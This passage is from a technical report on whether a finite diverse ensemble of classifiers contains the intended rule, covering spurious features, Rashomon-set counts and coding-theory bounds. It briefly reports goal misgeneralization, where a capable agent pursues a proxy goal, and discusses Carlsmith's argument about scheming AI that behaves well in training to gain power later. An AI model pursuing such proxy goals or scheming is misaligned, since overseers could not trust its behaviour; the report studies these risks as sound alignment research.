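# Whether a Finite Diverse Ensemble Contains the Intended Hypothesis

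## Training data that several rules fit, and the proposal to learn several of them

In supervised machine learning, a program receives labeled inputs and adjusts itself until it predicts the labels, but the labels often leave open which rule it learns. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier that recognizes the animals and one that looks only at the ground will both label every photograph correctly. They would disagree on a new photograph of a cow in the desert. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to motivate training several classifiers that all fit the original photographs but differ on new ones, then finding out which classifier is right. This works only if the right one is among them. The rest of this report examines whether a finite set can be expected to include it.

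The cow example is based on a real observation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image labeler. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Because a few photographs are weak evidence, they also trained a network on pictures from wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the camera locations in its training set and 41% of pictures from other locations.

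*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns the cow and camel example into a thought experiment in which most cows stand on grass, perhaps 80% in one country and 90% in another. A classifier that relies on the background gets the exceptions wrong, and the variation between countries suggests that the background is unreliable. Lee and colleagues remove both clues. In their data, the animal and the background agree on every labeled example, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over the other.

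A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every input, and a trained model implements one. The intended hypothesis, written h*, is the rule the designers want, which in this example labels photographs by the animal. The background is a proxy, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but not everywhere people will use the system. Even if a rule can use only these two features, four rules fit the training photographs perfectly.

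| Rule | Cow on grass (training) | Camel on sand (training) | Cow on sand (new) | Camel on grass (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Both: "cow" only for a cow on grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| Either: "cow" for any cow and for any grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |

An ordinary training run returns a single rule. Which one depends on inductive bias, the way a model's architecture, pretraining and training method make it more likely to learn some of the fitting rules than others. Lee and colleagues point out that training several models independently does not solve this problem, because each model has the same bias toward simple functions. A single model's uncertainty also does not reliably show that several rules fit the data. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a toy example with one reliable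 and one spurious feature. A model that has learned the spurious feature also computes its confidence from it, so it is highly confident on points it gets wrong.

### Why the ambiguity matters for AI systems

Mislabeling a cow on a beach is harmless, but the same ambiguity can affect what an AI system pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, on a video game called CoinRun. Only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

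This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways a model can acquire goals its developers did not intend. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that a correct specification can still produce an undesired goal. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with a wrong goal may be worse than an incompetent one, since it can use its capabilities to reach very bad states. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped a great deal, but this remedy requires designers to know which correlation to break and to be able to break it.

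It is also hard to predict which rule an agent will learn when several fit its training data. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes a similar maze experiment with colored crosses, rings and other shapes, in which shape tended to matter more than color. The two experiments used different objects and networks, and the reward did not determine the outcome in either.

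Language models face the same difficulty. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) observes that a small fine-tuning set may lack the counterexamples that separate the intended rule from others, so several rules can reach nearly the same loss but diverge elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a simple model of reinforcement learning on a mixture of fixed behaviors. Behaviors that earn less than the top training reward die out. Among those tied for the top, any that starts with more weight than another extends its lead during training, however badly it does on other tasks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states as a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may yield an agent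 that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

### The consistent set

Lee and colleagues make "fits the data equally well" precise. Let F be the class of rules under consideration, for instance everything a given network can compute. Let L(f) be the risk of a rule f, its average loss over the distribution that the training examples come from; with the simplest loss this is just the error rate. For a small number ε ≥ 0, they define the ε-optimal set as

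F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

This report calls the set of rules that fit the training data the consistent set. Other literatures use their own terms. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces the "Rashomon effect", in which many models fit the same data equally well, to Leo Breiman in 2001. It also cites work from 1982 onward on the "version space", the set of hypotheses consistent with the labels seen so far.

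This definition averages over the whole training distribution, so a million more photographs of cows on grass would not change the set. The set also depends on the tolerance ε. If one photograph in a hundred breaks the pairing of animal and background, the background rule has an error rate of 0.01, so it belongs to the consistent set at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.005. Real training rarely drives error low enough to make such fine distinctions reliably, so a nearly complete correlation can cause much the same trouble as a complete one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the corresponding point about goals. When situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true one are rare in training, a policy that pursues the proxy is still approximately optimal by the usual standard.

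The consistent set is usually infinite, and many of its members differ only on inputs that nobody cares about. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues use unlabeled target data, a collection D of N inputs drawn from outside the training distribution. In the running example, D would contain photographs of cows and camels on all sorts of ground, with no record of which animal is which. Two rules f and g are equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. The Dε-optimal set is the set of equivalence classes into which this relation divides F^ε. With two possible labels, there are at most 2^N classes, which is finite but enormous for any realistic N. The next section covers the actual number.

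What this reduction keeps depends entirely on D. Suppose the target photographs include cows on sand but no camels on grass. Then the animal rule and the "either" rule of the table fall into one class, and the background rule and the "both" rule fall into another. Lee and colleagues remark that the label of a single cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity. That label separates the animal rule from the background rule, but not from the "either" rule, which also predicts "cow".

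The target data must also contain inputs on which the intended rule and the proxy rule disagree. The share of such inputs is the mix rate, m. When m = 0, the training correlation holds throughout the target data, so the two rules fall into the same class and disagreement on D cannot distinguish them.

### Diversify, then select

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, has two stages. In the first, they train one neural network with shared earlier layers and a last layer split into K separate outputs, called heads. Every head must predict the training labels. Another term in the training objective pushes the heads to make different predictions on the unlabeled target data. The exact form of this term has large consequences, which a later section explains. The hope is that one head becomes an animal classifier and another a background classifier. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization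 via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares DivDis with a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The term "head" also covers these models.

To pick one head, the second stage needs information that the first stage did not have. One can label the target inputs on which the heads differ most, or a random sample of target inputs. One can also show a person which part of a training photograph each head relies on, and let them reject the head that relies on the grass.

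Selecting a head is comparatively easy. Lee and colleagues prove that if the best head's error rate on target data is lower than the runner-up's by a margin Δ, then 2(ln 2K − ln δ)/Δ² randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of K heads with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this is 36 labels for 2 heads and 54 for 20. The number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of heads if the margin stays fixed, but adding heads may also narrow the margin, which increases the number of labels faster. The bound does not guarantee that the best available head performs well.

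The whole method therefore depends on containment, meaning that the intended rule, h*, is among the heads. Benoit and colleagues state that if the first stage misses h*, the second cannot make up for it, because it chooses only from what the first stage found. They therefore study the first stage alone, assuming an oracle that always chooses the best available head.

The table illustrates the cap. Suppose the two heads have learned "background" and "both", and the four kinds of photograph are equally common in the target data. The background head is then right half the time and the "both" head three quarters of the time, so no number of labels can raise accuracy above 75%. Requesting labels only where the heads disagree can also hide this shortfall. These heads disagree only about camels on grass, which the "both" head always classifies correctly, so it scores 100% on the queried labels while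 calling every cow in the desert a camel. Labeling a random sample would have exposed the error but not fixed it, because neither head classifies those cows correctly.

Barzdukas and colleagues built something similar in a language model, for a different purpose. They fine-tuned a small model to behave as a mixture of two characters. One answered questions marked "A" and refused those marked "B", and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then selected the first character. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions marked B. Neither character answered both kinds, so choosing between them could not produce a model that did, even though the model had answered about 65% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning.

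One way around the cap is to combine heads instead of choosing one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) allows that the desired classifier might be some function of the whole ensemble. With heads for "background", "both" and "either", one can rebuild the animal rule exactly by using the answer of "both" on grass and of "either" on sand. But someone has to know that this combination is the right one, and finding it takes a larger search than picking one of three heads.

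### What it means to contain the intended rule

"The ensemble contains h*" can mean three different things, and results about one do not carry over automatically to another.

- **Exact containment:** some head gives the same label as h* on every possible input.
- **Containment on the target data:** some head agrees with h* on all N unlabeled inputs, so the two lie in the same class of the Dε-optimal set. They may still differ on inputs outside D.
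- **Approximate containment:** some head reaches a stated accuracy, measured against h*, on the target distribution.

Experiments with an oracle, like those of Benoit and colleagues, measure approximate containment, and their accuracy threshold must be chosen carefully. At a mix rate of m, the background rule has accuracy 1 − m on target data. If m is 5%, its accuracy is 95%, so a threshold of 90% would count an ensemble of pure background classifiers as a success. The sections below state which meaning of containment each result uses.

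Coverage is a related but more demanding idea. It needs a distance between rules, and a natural one is the probability that two rules disagree on a random input, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses for linear classifiers. Coverage measures how far an arbitrary member of the consistent set lies from its nearest head, either in the worst case or on average. Lee and colleagues aim for it because the training data don't favor any member of the set over another. If every member lies within distance τ of some head, and h* is a member, then some head has accuracy at least 1 − τ. But h* is a member only if the class F can express it and the training labels follow it closely enough.

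The converse fails, since an ensemble can contain h* and cover the rest of the set badly. Two ensembles can also cover the set equally well when only one of them contains h*. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the heads "animal" and "background" leave each of the other two rules in the table at distance 1/4. The heads "both" and "either" give the same coverage, in the worst case and on average, but only the first pair includes the rule the designers wanted.

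## How many predictors fit the same training data

The cow and camel table had just four rules because rules could depend only on the animal and the ground. The number changes under other restrictions, sometimes by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The number of rules that fit is therefore undefined until we specify which rules are allowed and when two of them count as different.

### Four ways to count

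If predictors are unrestricted, training fixes only the labels of the training inputs. With q classes and N target inputs, each target input can independently take any of the q labels, so q^N labelings fit. Benoit and colleagues make this point about neural networks large enough to express any labeling. Twenty photographs and two classes give 2^20 = 1,048,576 labelings. With 65 classes, as in one of the image datasets they use, 20 photographs give about 1.8 × 10^36. In the two-class case, learning the label of one target photograph halves the count but gives no information about the other 19. Narrowing the count to one labeling requires labeling all 20 photographs, at which point an ensemble adds nothing.

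Linear classifiers are far more limited. Suppose each input is a point in d-dimensional space and a rule is a plane through the origin, with one label on each side. In 1965, Thomas Cover published an exact count of the labelings that such rules can produce. The count requires the points to be in general position, which in three dimensions means that no three lie in a common plane with the origin.

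C(N, d) is the number of labelings that planes through the origin can produce for N points in general position in d dimensions. We can calculate it by adding one point at a time. Each existing labeling extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some plane that produces the labeling can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through the new point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) labelings extend in both ways. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), which makes C(N, d) twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to d − 1. For 20 points in three dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382.

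Training labels cut the number further. Adding one training example to the 20 target points makes 21 points, which have 422 labelings. By symmetry, half of these label the example correctly, which leaves 211 labelings of the target points. The advantage over the unrestricted class disappears as the dimension rises.

| Dimensions | Linear labelings of 20 points | Share of all 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
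| 2 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 382 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

This matters for DivDis, whose heads are linear functions of features from a shared network. ResNet-50, a standard image network, supplies 2,048 such features. If the feature vectors of the training and target inputs are all linearly independent, which requires at most 2,048 inputs in total, a head can fit any labels on the target inputs together with any training labels. Linearity restricts a head only when there are many more inputs than features.

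In linear regression, where the output is a number, the exact fits form a continuum, so we measure their dimension instead of counting them. With d weights and n linearly independent training examples, where n < d, the examples impose n equations and the solutions form a flat space of dimension d − n. A model with 100 weights and 30 independent examples therefore has a 70-dimensional space of exact fits. If some examples are not independent, n counts only the independent ones. For example, if a model has only two features and they are equal in every training example, the examples give only one independent equation, however many there are. A line of weightings then fits the data, including those that put all the weight on either feature.

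*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gives a nonlinear example. In a textbook epidemic model, early case numbers grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine this difference but not β and D individually. Pairs (β, D) that fit the early data equally well can predict peak infections that differ by orders of magnitude.

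Ignoring the exact weights can also turn the continuum back into a finite set. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for sparse linear models, which may use at most k of p features. It collects the feature subsets whose best achievable loss is close to the optimum. With 20 features and at most three in use, there are 1,351 subsets to consider.

The cow table is the smallest case of another count. Suppose a rule can depend only on F yes-or-no concepts (F is a number here, not the class of rules), and that in every training example either all F concepts are present and the label is "yes", or none is and the label is "no". Training then settles the label for two of the 2^F combinations of concepts and leaves 2^F − 2 open, so 2^(2^F − 2) rules fit. For two concepts, A and B, these are the four rules in the table: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B".

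With more concepts the number explodes, and almost all of the growth comes from rules that mix concepts.

| Concepts | Combinations absent from training | Rules that fit | Rules using only one concept | Rules using every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 3 | 55 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 4 | 16,148 |

Many of these rules are perverse because one more sign of a cow can change their answer from "cow" to "camel". It seems reasonable to exclude such rules, which leaves 4, 18 and 166 rules for two, three and four concepts. The count for four concepts is down from 16,384 but still large. If only u of the open combinations occur among the target inputs, the full set of rules falls into 2^u classes, and rules in the same class give the same answers on those inputs.

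The last way to count rules is to limit the length of their descriptions. There are 2^j strings of exactly j bits, so any fixed programming language has fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits. For k = 10 that is at most 2,047 programs, regardless of the number of target inputs. Most labelings have no short program. Of all two-class labelings of 1,000 photographs, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program of at most 980 bits.

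This bound is useful when the intended rule is short, but nobody knows how to write a short program that recognizes a cow. The stored weights of a trained network are a very long description. At 32 bits each, 25 million weights take 800 million bits. A rule's length also depends on the programming language used to write it. Switching between general-purpose languages changes the length by at most a constant, though for short rules the constant can exceed the length itself.

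### Exact counts for decision trees

The numbers so far describe what a class permits, but for a few simple classes researchers have also counted the rules that fit real data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every near-optimal model is intractable in general but feasible for discrete classes such as sparse decision trees. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about an input determine a path to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the label.

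A decision tree of depth at most d over p features is either a single leaf or a choice of one feature followed by two smaller trees over the other p − 1 features. If each leaf predicts the more common label among the training examples that reach it, the number of trees is T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², starting from T(0, p) = 1. For depth four and 20 features, this gives 8.4 × 10^18, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figure.

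*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to list all the near-optimal trees. A tree's score is its share of misclassified examples plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and the list includes every tree whose score is within a factor 1 + ε of the best. To avoid building every possible tree, the paper's algorithm, TreeFARMS, grows partial trees and discards one as soon as its finished leaves alone push the score over this threshold, because completing the tree could not bring the score back down.

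On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, about 10^8 decision trees score within 10% of the best score. In 46 seconds, a Bayesian method that samples trees according to how well they explain the data found 488 distinct trees. Training standard tree learners on many subsets of the data produced around 20,000. Most of the trees from these two methods were not within 10% of the best score. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether people reoffend, a smaller leaf penalty and a 15% tolerance gave 10^12 trees.

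Repeated training with some randomness is the obvious way to collect different models for an ensemble, but in this comparison it found only a tiny fraction of the models on the full list. Xin and colleagues remark that they could not have known this without that list.

The tree counts overstate the ambiguity, though. Different trees can compute the same rule. For example, one tree for "A and B" tests A first and another tests B first. A near-optimal tree also need not have near-zero error, because predicting who will reoffend is a noisy task, and a tree that scores 15% worse than the best may just be a somewhat worse predictor. The 10^12 trees for COMPAS are therefore an upper bound on the number of distinct rules, and some of those rules can be distinguished on the training data.

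More recent work has counted larger sets in less time. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set can exceed 10^12 trees with only ten features and depth four. Its algorithm lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop early and still have the best ones. This makes the exact choice of tolerance less important, since setting it slightly too high can otherwise produce billions of trees.

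Heile and colleagues developed PRAXIS, a method that is faster than exact enumeration but isn't guaranteed to find the complete set. It estimates how good a partial tree can become by completing it with a fast heuristic. On every dataset where exact enumeration was possible, it recovered more than 98% of the set on average. On a customer dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took nearly 35 hours. Heile and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that even a large set of near-optimal models makes up only about 10^−37 or 10^−38 percent of its class. A class can therefore contain a vast number of equally good rules even when good rules are an extremely small fraction of it.

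The number of rivals also depends on how people prepare data for these algorithms. A measurement such as age has to be turned into yes-or-no questions ("under 40?"), and earlier methods allowed only a few cutoffs. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, allow a cutoff between any two values that occur, which gives one of their datasets 1,540,012 possible cutoffs. They added cutoffs gradually on eight datasets and found that coarse cutoffs missed many trees, some important features, and some examples on which good trees disagree. The important features usually appeared early, while the number of trees was slowest to level off, so much of the late growth came from trees that used no new feature. These trees matter less for containment than trees that rely on different features.

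Even for trees, exact counting soon becomes impractical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) observes that a full list gives a complete picture but quickly becomes too long to use. Nobody has such a list for neural networks, so the evidence there comes from examples of individual networks that fit the training data.

### What retraining a network reveals

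D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They test for this by repeating a procedure while changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, and comparing the resulting models on unfamiliar data.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 ResNet-50 networks trained with different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It also describes 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger pretrained network called BiT. Within each group, the models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. The models were also tested on ObjectNet, an unfamiliar test set that shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions.

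| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Average disagreement between two runs, ImageNet | 16% | 6% |
| Average disagreement between two runs, ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Standard deviation between runs, ObjectNet | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

Two ResNet-50 runs thus gave different answers on half of the ObjectNet photographs, but the last two rows show that accuracy barely varied across runs. With 50 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, no run can have been more than about two points above the average of 25.9%. The runs differed mainly in which mistakes they made. An ensemble of all 50 would have been diverse by any measure of disagreement without containing an accurate classifier for ObjectNet.

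In other tests the differences were more useful. On heavily pixelated images, ResNet-50 accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times the spread on clean images, and accuracy on clean images did not predict which runs would do better. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at deciding what a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between each model's gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models that were nearly tied on the task relied on these associations to very different degrees.

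D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example comes closest to the count with coinciding concepts. Linear models that predict a trait from a person's genes usually use one variant from each cluster of variants that nearly always occur together, and almost any choice predicts equally well. With 100 clusters of five variants each, there are 5^100, or about 10^70, possible choices. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such models of eye pressure from mostly British data. All performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more widely. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.135, so a model's performance on British participants was a poor guide to its performance on non-British participants.

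These experiments give a lower bound on the number of predictors that fit the training data. Fifty runs can find at most 50 members of the consistent set, all from the part that one training procedure tends to reach. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative and do not claim to explore the set exhaustively.

### How many labelings a network can learn

Another approach is to ask how many labelings of the same images a network would learn rather than memorize. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) measured this with an agreement score. They labeled a set of training images, trained two networks on those labels from different random starting points, and recorded how often the two agreed on new images. Agreement is high if the labels follow a pattern that the networks pick up, but near 50% for two-class labels if the networks can only memorize them.

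Atanov and colleagues used 45,000 training images and 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Labelings that put five of the classes on one side and five on the other scored high. Twenty labelings drawn uniformly at random from all labelings scored close to 50%, although the networks fitted the training labels perfectly. Learnable labelings therefore cannot make up a large share of the total.

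The researchers then searched for other labelings with high agreement. They used a neural network encoder that maps each image to a point in a 32-dimensional space, where every plane through the origin defines a labeling. They trained the encoder so that a random plane would give high agreement and the images would spread evenly. The even spread makes planes at right angles label the images almost independently. The 32 labelings they extracted matched the agreement scores of human labelings, at roughly 0.85. They were also nearly unrelated to one another, with an average similarity of 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

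Some of the new labelings seemed to follow color, such as blue sky or water against orange. Others were hard to interpret. In an extreme case, each image was labeled by whether one particular pixel was greener than a threshold. Networks learned this rule with 96% accuracy on new images, and replacing all the other pixels with noise made almost no difference. The two groups of images would look random to a person.

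Thirty-two is also a lower bound, and probably a very loose one. Cover's formula gives about 10^112 labelings of 50,000 points by planes through the origin in 32 dimensions. The encoder's training favored high agreement for random planes in general, so many of these labelings may be learnable, though most would be near-copies of one another. Still, 10^112 is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^15,000 possible labelings.

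The 32 labelings give the same image different labels, so they cannot all fit a single training set. Different labelings fit the same training data when they agree on every image in it. Atanov and colleagues created this situation by training only on images where a human labeling and a discovered one agree, then testing on the rest. The network's predictions tended to match whichever labeling had the higher agreement score. On the original ten-class task, a partial version of this method reduced accuracy from 78% with a random split to 41%.

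A rival labeling can be found without a search. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, one experiment used the outputs of an untrained network with random weights as the second labeling. Accuracy at recognizing blond hair fell from 94% to 42%, worse than guessing. No one would have listed this network's outputs among the proxies to look out for.

### Whether the size of the count matters

Some researchers would accept these numbers but deny that they pose much of a problem. They would argue that nearly all the predictors that fit the training data are artificial constructions, and that a learner will only come across a few natural ones.

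Most details of a physical object make no difference to things far away from it, and a small summary captures those that do. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in online essays in 2020 and 2021, these summaries are roughly the concepts that people use, and many different kinds of learner will arrive at about the same ones. "Cow" would be such a concept, unlike "cow, unless the top left pixel is green". If the hypothesis is right, the relevant number is how many natural concepts fit the training labels, and a small ensemble might hold them all.

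Collin Burns made a related argument about language models in 2022. Burns had helped develop a way to search a model's internal activations for features that behave like truth, for example by giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Burns expected a model to contain only a few of these features, such as one for what the model treats as true and one for what a person would say. A few more bits of information would then be enough to pick the right one, such as three bits for eight candidates.

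Backgrounds such as grass and sand, however, are natural abstractions just as much as cows and camels are. A single model may therefore learn the wrong natural concept, but the case for an ensemble still holds as long as there are few natural candidates.

The green pixel is more troublesome because it shows that networks can readily learn rules no person would call natural, though it doesn't show that they would learn such a rule when an ordinary concept fits equally well. Atanov and colleagues' experiments with coinciding labelings are better evidence on that point, because the networks often learned a discovered labeling rather than the human one. Most human labelings had no close match among the discovered ones, but the matches improved when the researchers based the search on a pretrained network that largely ignores color. Which concepts are natural for a learner therefore depends partly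 on its design and training.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), a reply to Burns's approach, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the consistency condition perfectly, whether or not it relates to truth. In one experiment they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, and the search found which word was present instead of which answer was true. Consistency alone does not keep the number of truth-like features small. But the proof allows arbitrary functions of the activations, whereas the method normally searches only linear ones, so it does not settle how many such features a real model has.

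The number of rules that fit can also be far larger than the number of features. Suppose there are just eight natural features and all of them coincide in training. Then eight single-feature rules fit the training data, but so do 2^254 (about 3 × 10^76) functions of all eight features. Burns's three bits are enough only if each candidate relies on one feature. Whether trained heads do so is an empirical question, and a later section gives reasons they often may not.

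In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to counting arguments in general. They are responding to a different use of counting, in Joseph Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith gives some weight to the argument that training could easily produce a goal that leads to scheming because there are very many such goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data from the same source.

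Training does not pick uniformly among all the labelings that fit. If it did, a network trained on CIFAR-10 would get 10% of new images right, but it gets around 90%. The agreement scores above are also evidence of this, since uniformly chosen labelings are almost never learnable. So if 64 rules fit, the intended one's chance of being learned need not be 1 in 64, and could be close to one or close to zero.

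Defenders of counting reply that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Among programs of a fixed, large length, a rule that needs only k bits leaves the remaining bits free, so about one program in 2^k computes it. A rule whose description is 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times as many programs. Counted this way, simple rules dominate, and ordinary generalization is unsurprising. Atanov and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that networks with random weights, before any training, already produce labelings that other networks can learn, and that those labelings resemble one another more than the discovered ones do, with an average similarity of 0.68. But if the proxy is simpler than the intended rule, this way of counting favors the proxy. If "grass" takes 10 bits fewer to describe than "cow", 1,024 times as many programs compute "grass".

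Success on new data from the same source is also weak evidence about the cases that matter here. The animal and background rules would be equally accurate on such data, much as D'Amour and colleagues' models performed almost equally well on it but differed on other data. Belrose and Pope are right that the rules training finds are a better guide than the rules that exist, but ordinary test accuracy cannot show which of the equally accurate rules training has found.

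Their objection is weaker against an ensemble trained for diversity. It relies on the biases of ordinary training, which finds only a narrow and fairly simple subset of the rules that fit the training data. The harder a diversity term pushes heads away from the rule that ordinary training would find, the less those biases keep them from learning the strange rules that make up most of the full set.

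## How many heads it takes to cover the possibilities

A diversity term pushes heads apart, but heads can be far from one another and still all be far from the intended rule h*. Let the distance between two rules be the number of the N target inputs on which they give different labels. A head at distance r from h* then has an accuracy of 1 − r/N on those inputs. In the terms of coding theory, a set of heads is a packing at distance d if every two heads are at least d apart, and a covering with radius r if every consistent rule lies within r of some head.

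If the heads form a covering with radius r, at least one of them has an accuracy of at least 1 − r/N, whichever consistent rule is h*. A packing does not guarantee this. A diversity term can be computed during training because it compares the heads only with each other, but for the same reason it rewards something closer to a packing.

### Heads that are far apart and all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that, with two classes and N target inputs that heads can label in any way, there can be 2N − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none has an accuracy above 50%. For 100 target photographs, that is 199 heads.

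The proof starts from a Hadamard matrix, an N-by-N grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. Each row serves as a labeling of the N target inputs, with +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Adding the opposite of every row, with all its signs flipped, gives 2N labelings, called codewords. A row matches the opposite of another row wherever the two rows differ, which is also on half of the inputs, and it never matches its own opposite. Any two codewords therefore agree on at most half of the inputs.

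The intended rule h* may not be one of these codewords, so the next step shifts the whole code to include it. On every input where the first codeword differs from h*, the shift flips the labels of all the codewords, which turns the first codeword into h*. Flipping both labels on an input doesn't change whether two codewords match there, so all the distances stay the same. The other 2N − 1 codewords are the heads, and each therefore agrees with h* on at most half of the inputs.

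For example, suppose the first of four target photographs shows a cow and the other three show camels. If 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel", h* is 1000. The first codeword, 0000, differs from h* only on the first photograph, so flipping that label gives h*.

| Codeword | After the flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1000 | this is h* |
| 0101 | 1101 | 50% |
| 0011 | 1011 | 50% |
| 0110 | 1110 | 50% |
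| 1111 | 0111 | 0% |
| 1010 | 0010 | 50% |
| 1100 | 0100 | 50% |
| 1001 | 0001 | 50% |

The last seven rows are a diverse ensemble whose best member is right half the time.

With two classes and many heads, the limit that lets heads agree on up to half of the inputs cannot be made much stricter. Among any three heads, at least two must agree on each input. For ten heads, the average agreement between pairs is at least 4/9, and this minimum approaches one half as the number of heads grows.

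The construction works only if a Hadamard matrix of order N exists, a condition that Benoit and colleagues do not state. This requires N to be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. For N = 3 the proposition is false. Two heads that agree on at most half of three inputs must differ on at least two, and a set of labelings in which every pair differs that much can have at most four members. One of them is h*, which leaves room for three other heads instead of five. The exception matters little for large N, because one can take the code for the next multiple of 4 and drop up to three inputs. For N = 99, this raises the limit on agreement and accuracy from 50% to 50.5%.

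*Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it was still unknown whether a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. It also describes Raymond Paley's method, which gives a matrix of size 2(q + 1) whenever q is a prime power that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Taking q = 49 gives a matrix for N = 100. The smallest unsettled size used to be 668. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and two collaborators, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found matrices of that size and every other unsettled size up to 2,000.

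For more than two classes, Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result when the number of classes q is prime and the number of inputs N is a power of q. There can then be qN − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most 1/q of the inputs and none has an accuracy above 1/q. For example, with three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 such heads, each right on at most three inputs.

These are existence proofs. Someone who knew h* chose the heads to avoid it, and the argument gives no reason to think that training would find such a set. The proofs do show that the heads' diversity alone doesn't guarantee that one of them is good.

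### When spreading does guarantee coverage

The 2N − 1 heads do not include h*, the only other labeling that agrees with each of them on at most half of the inputs.

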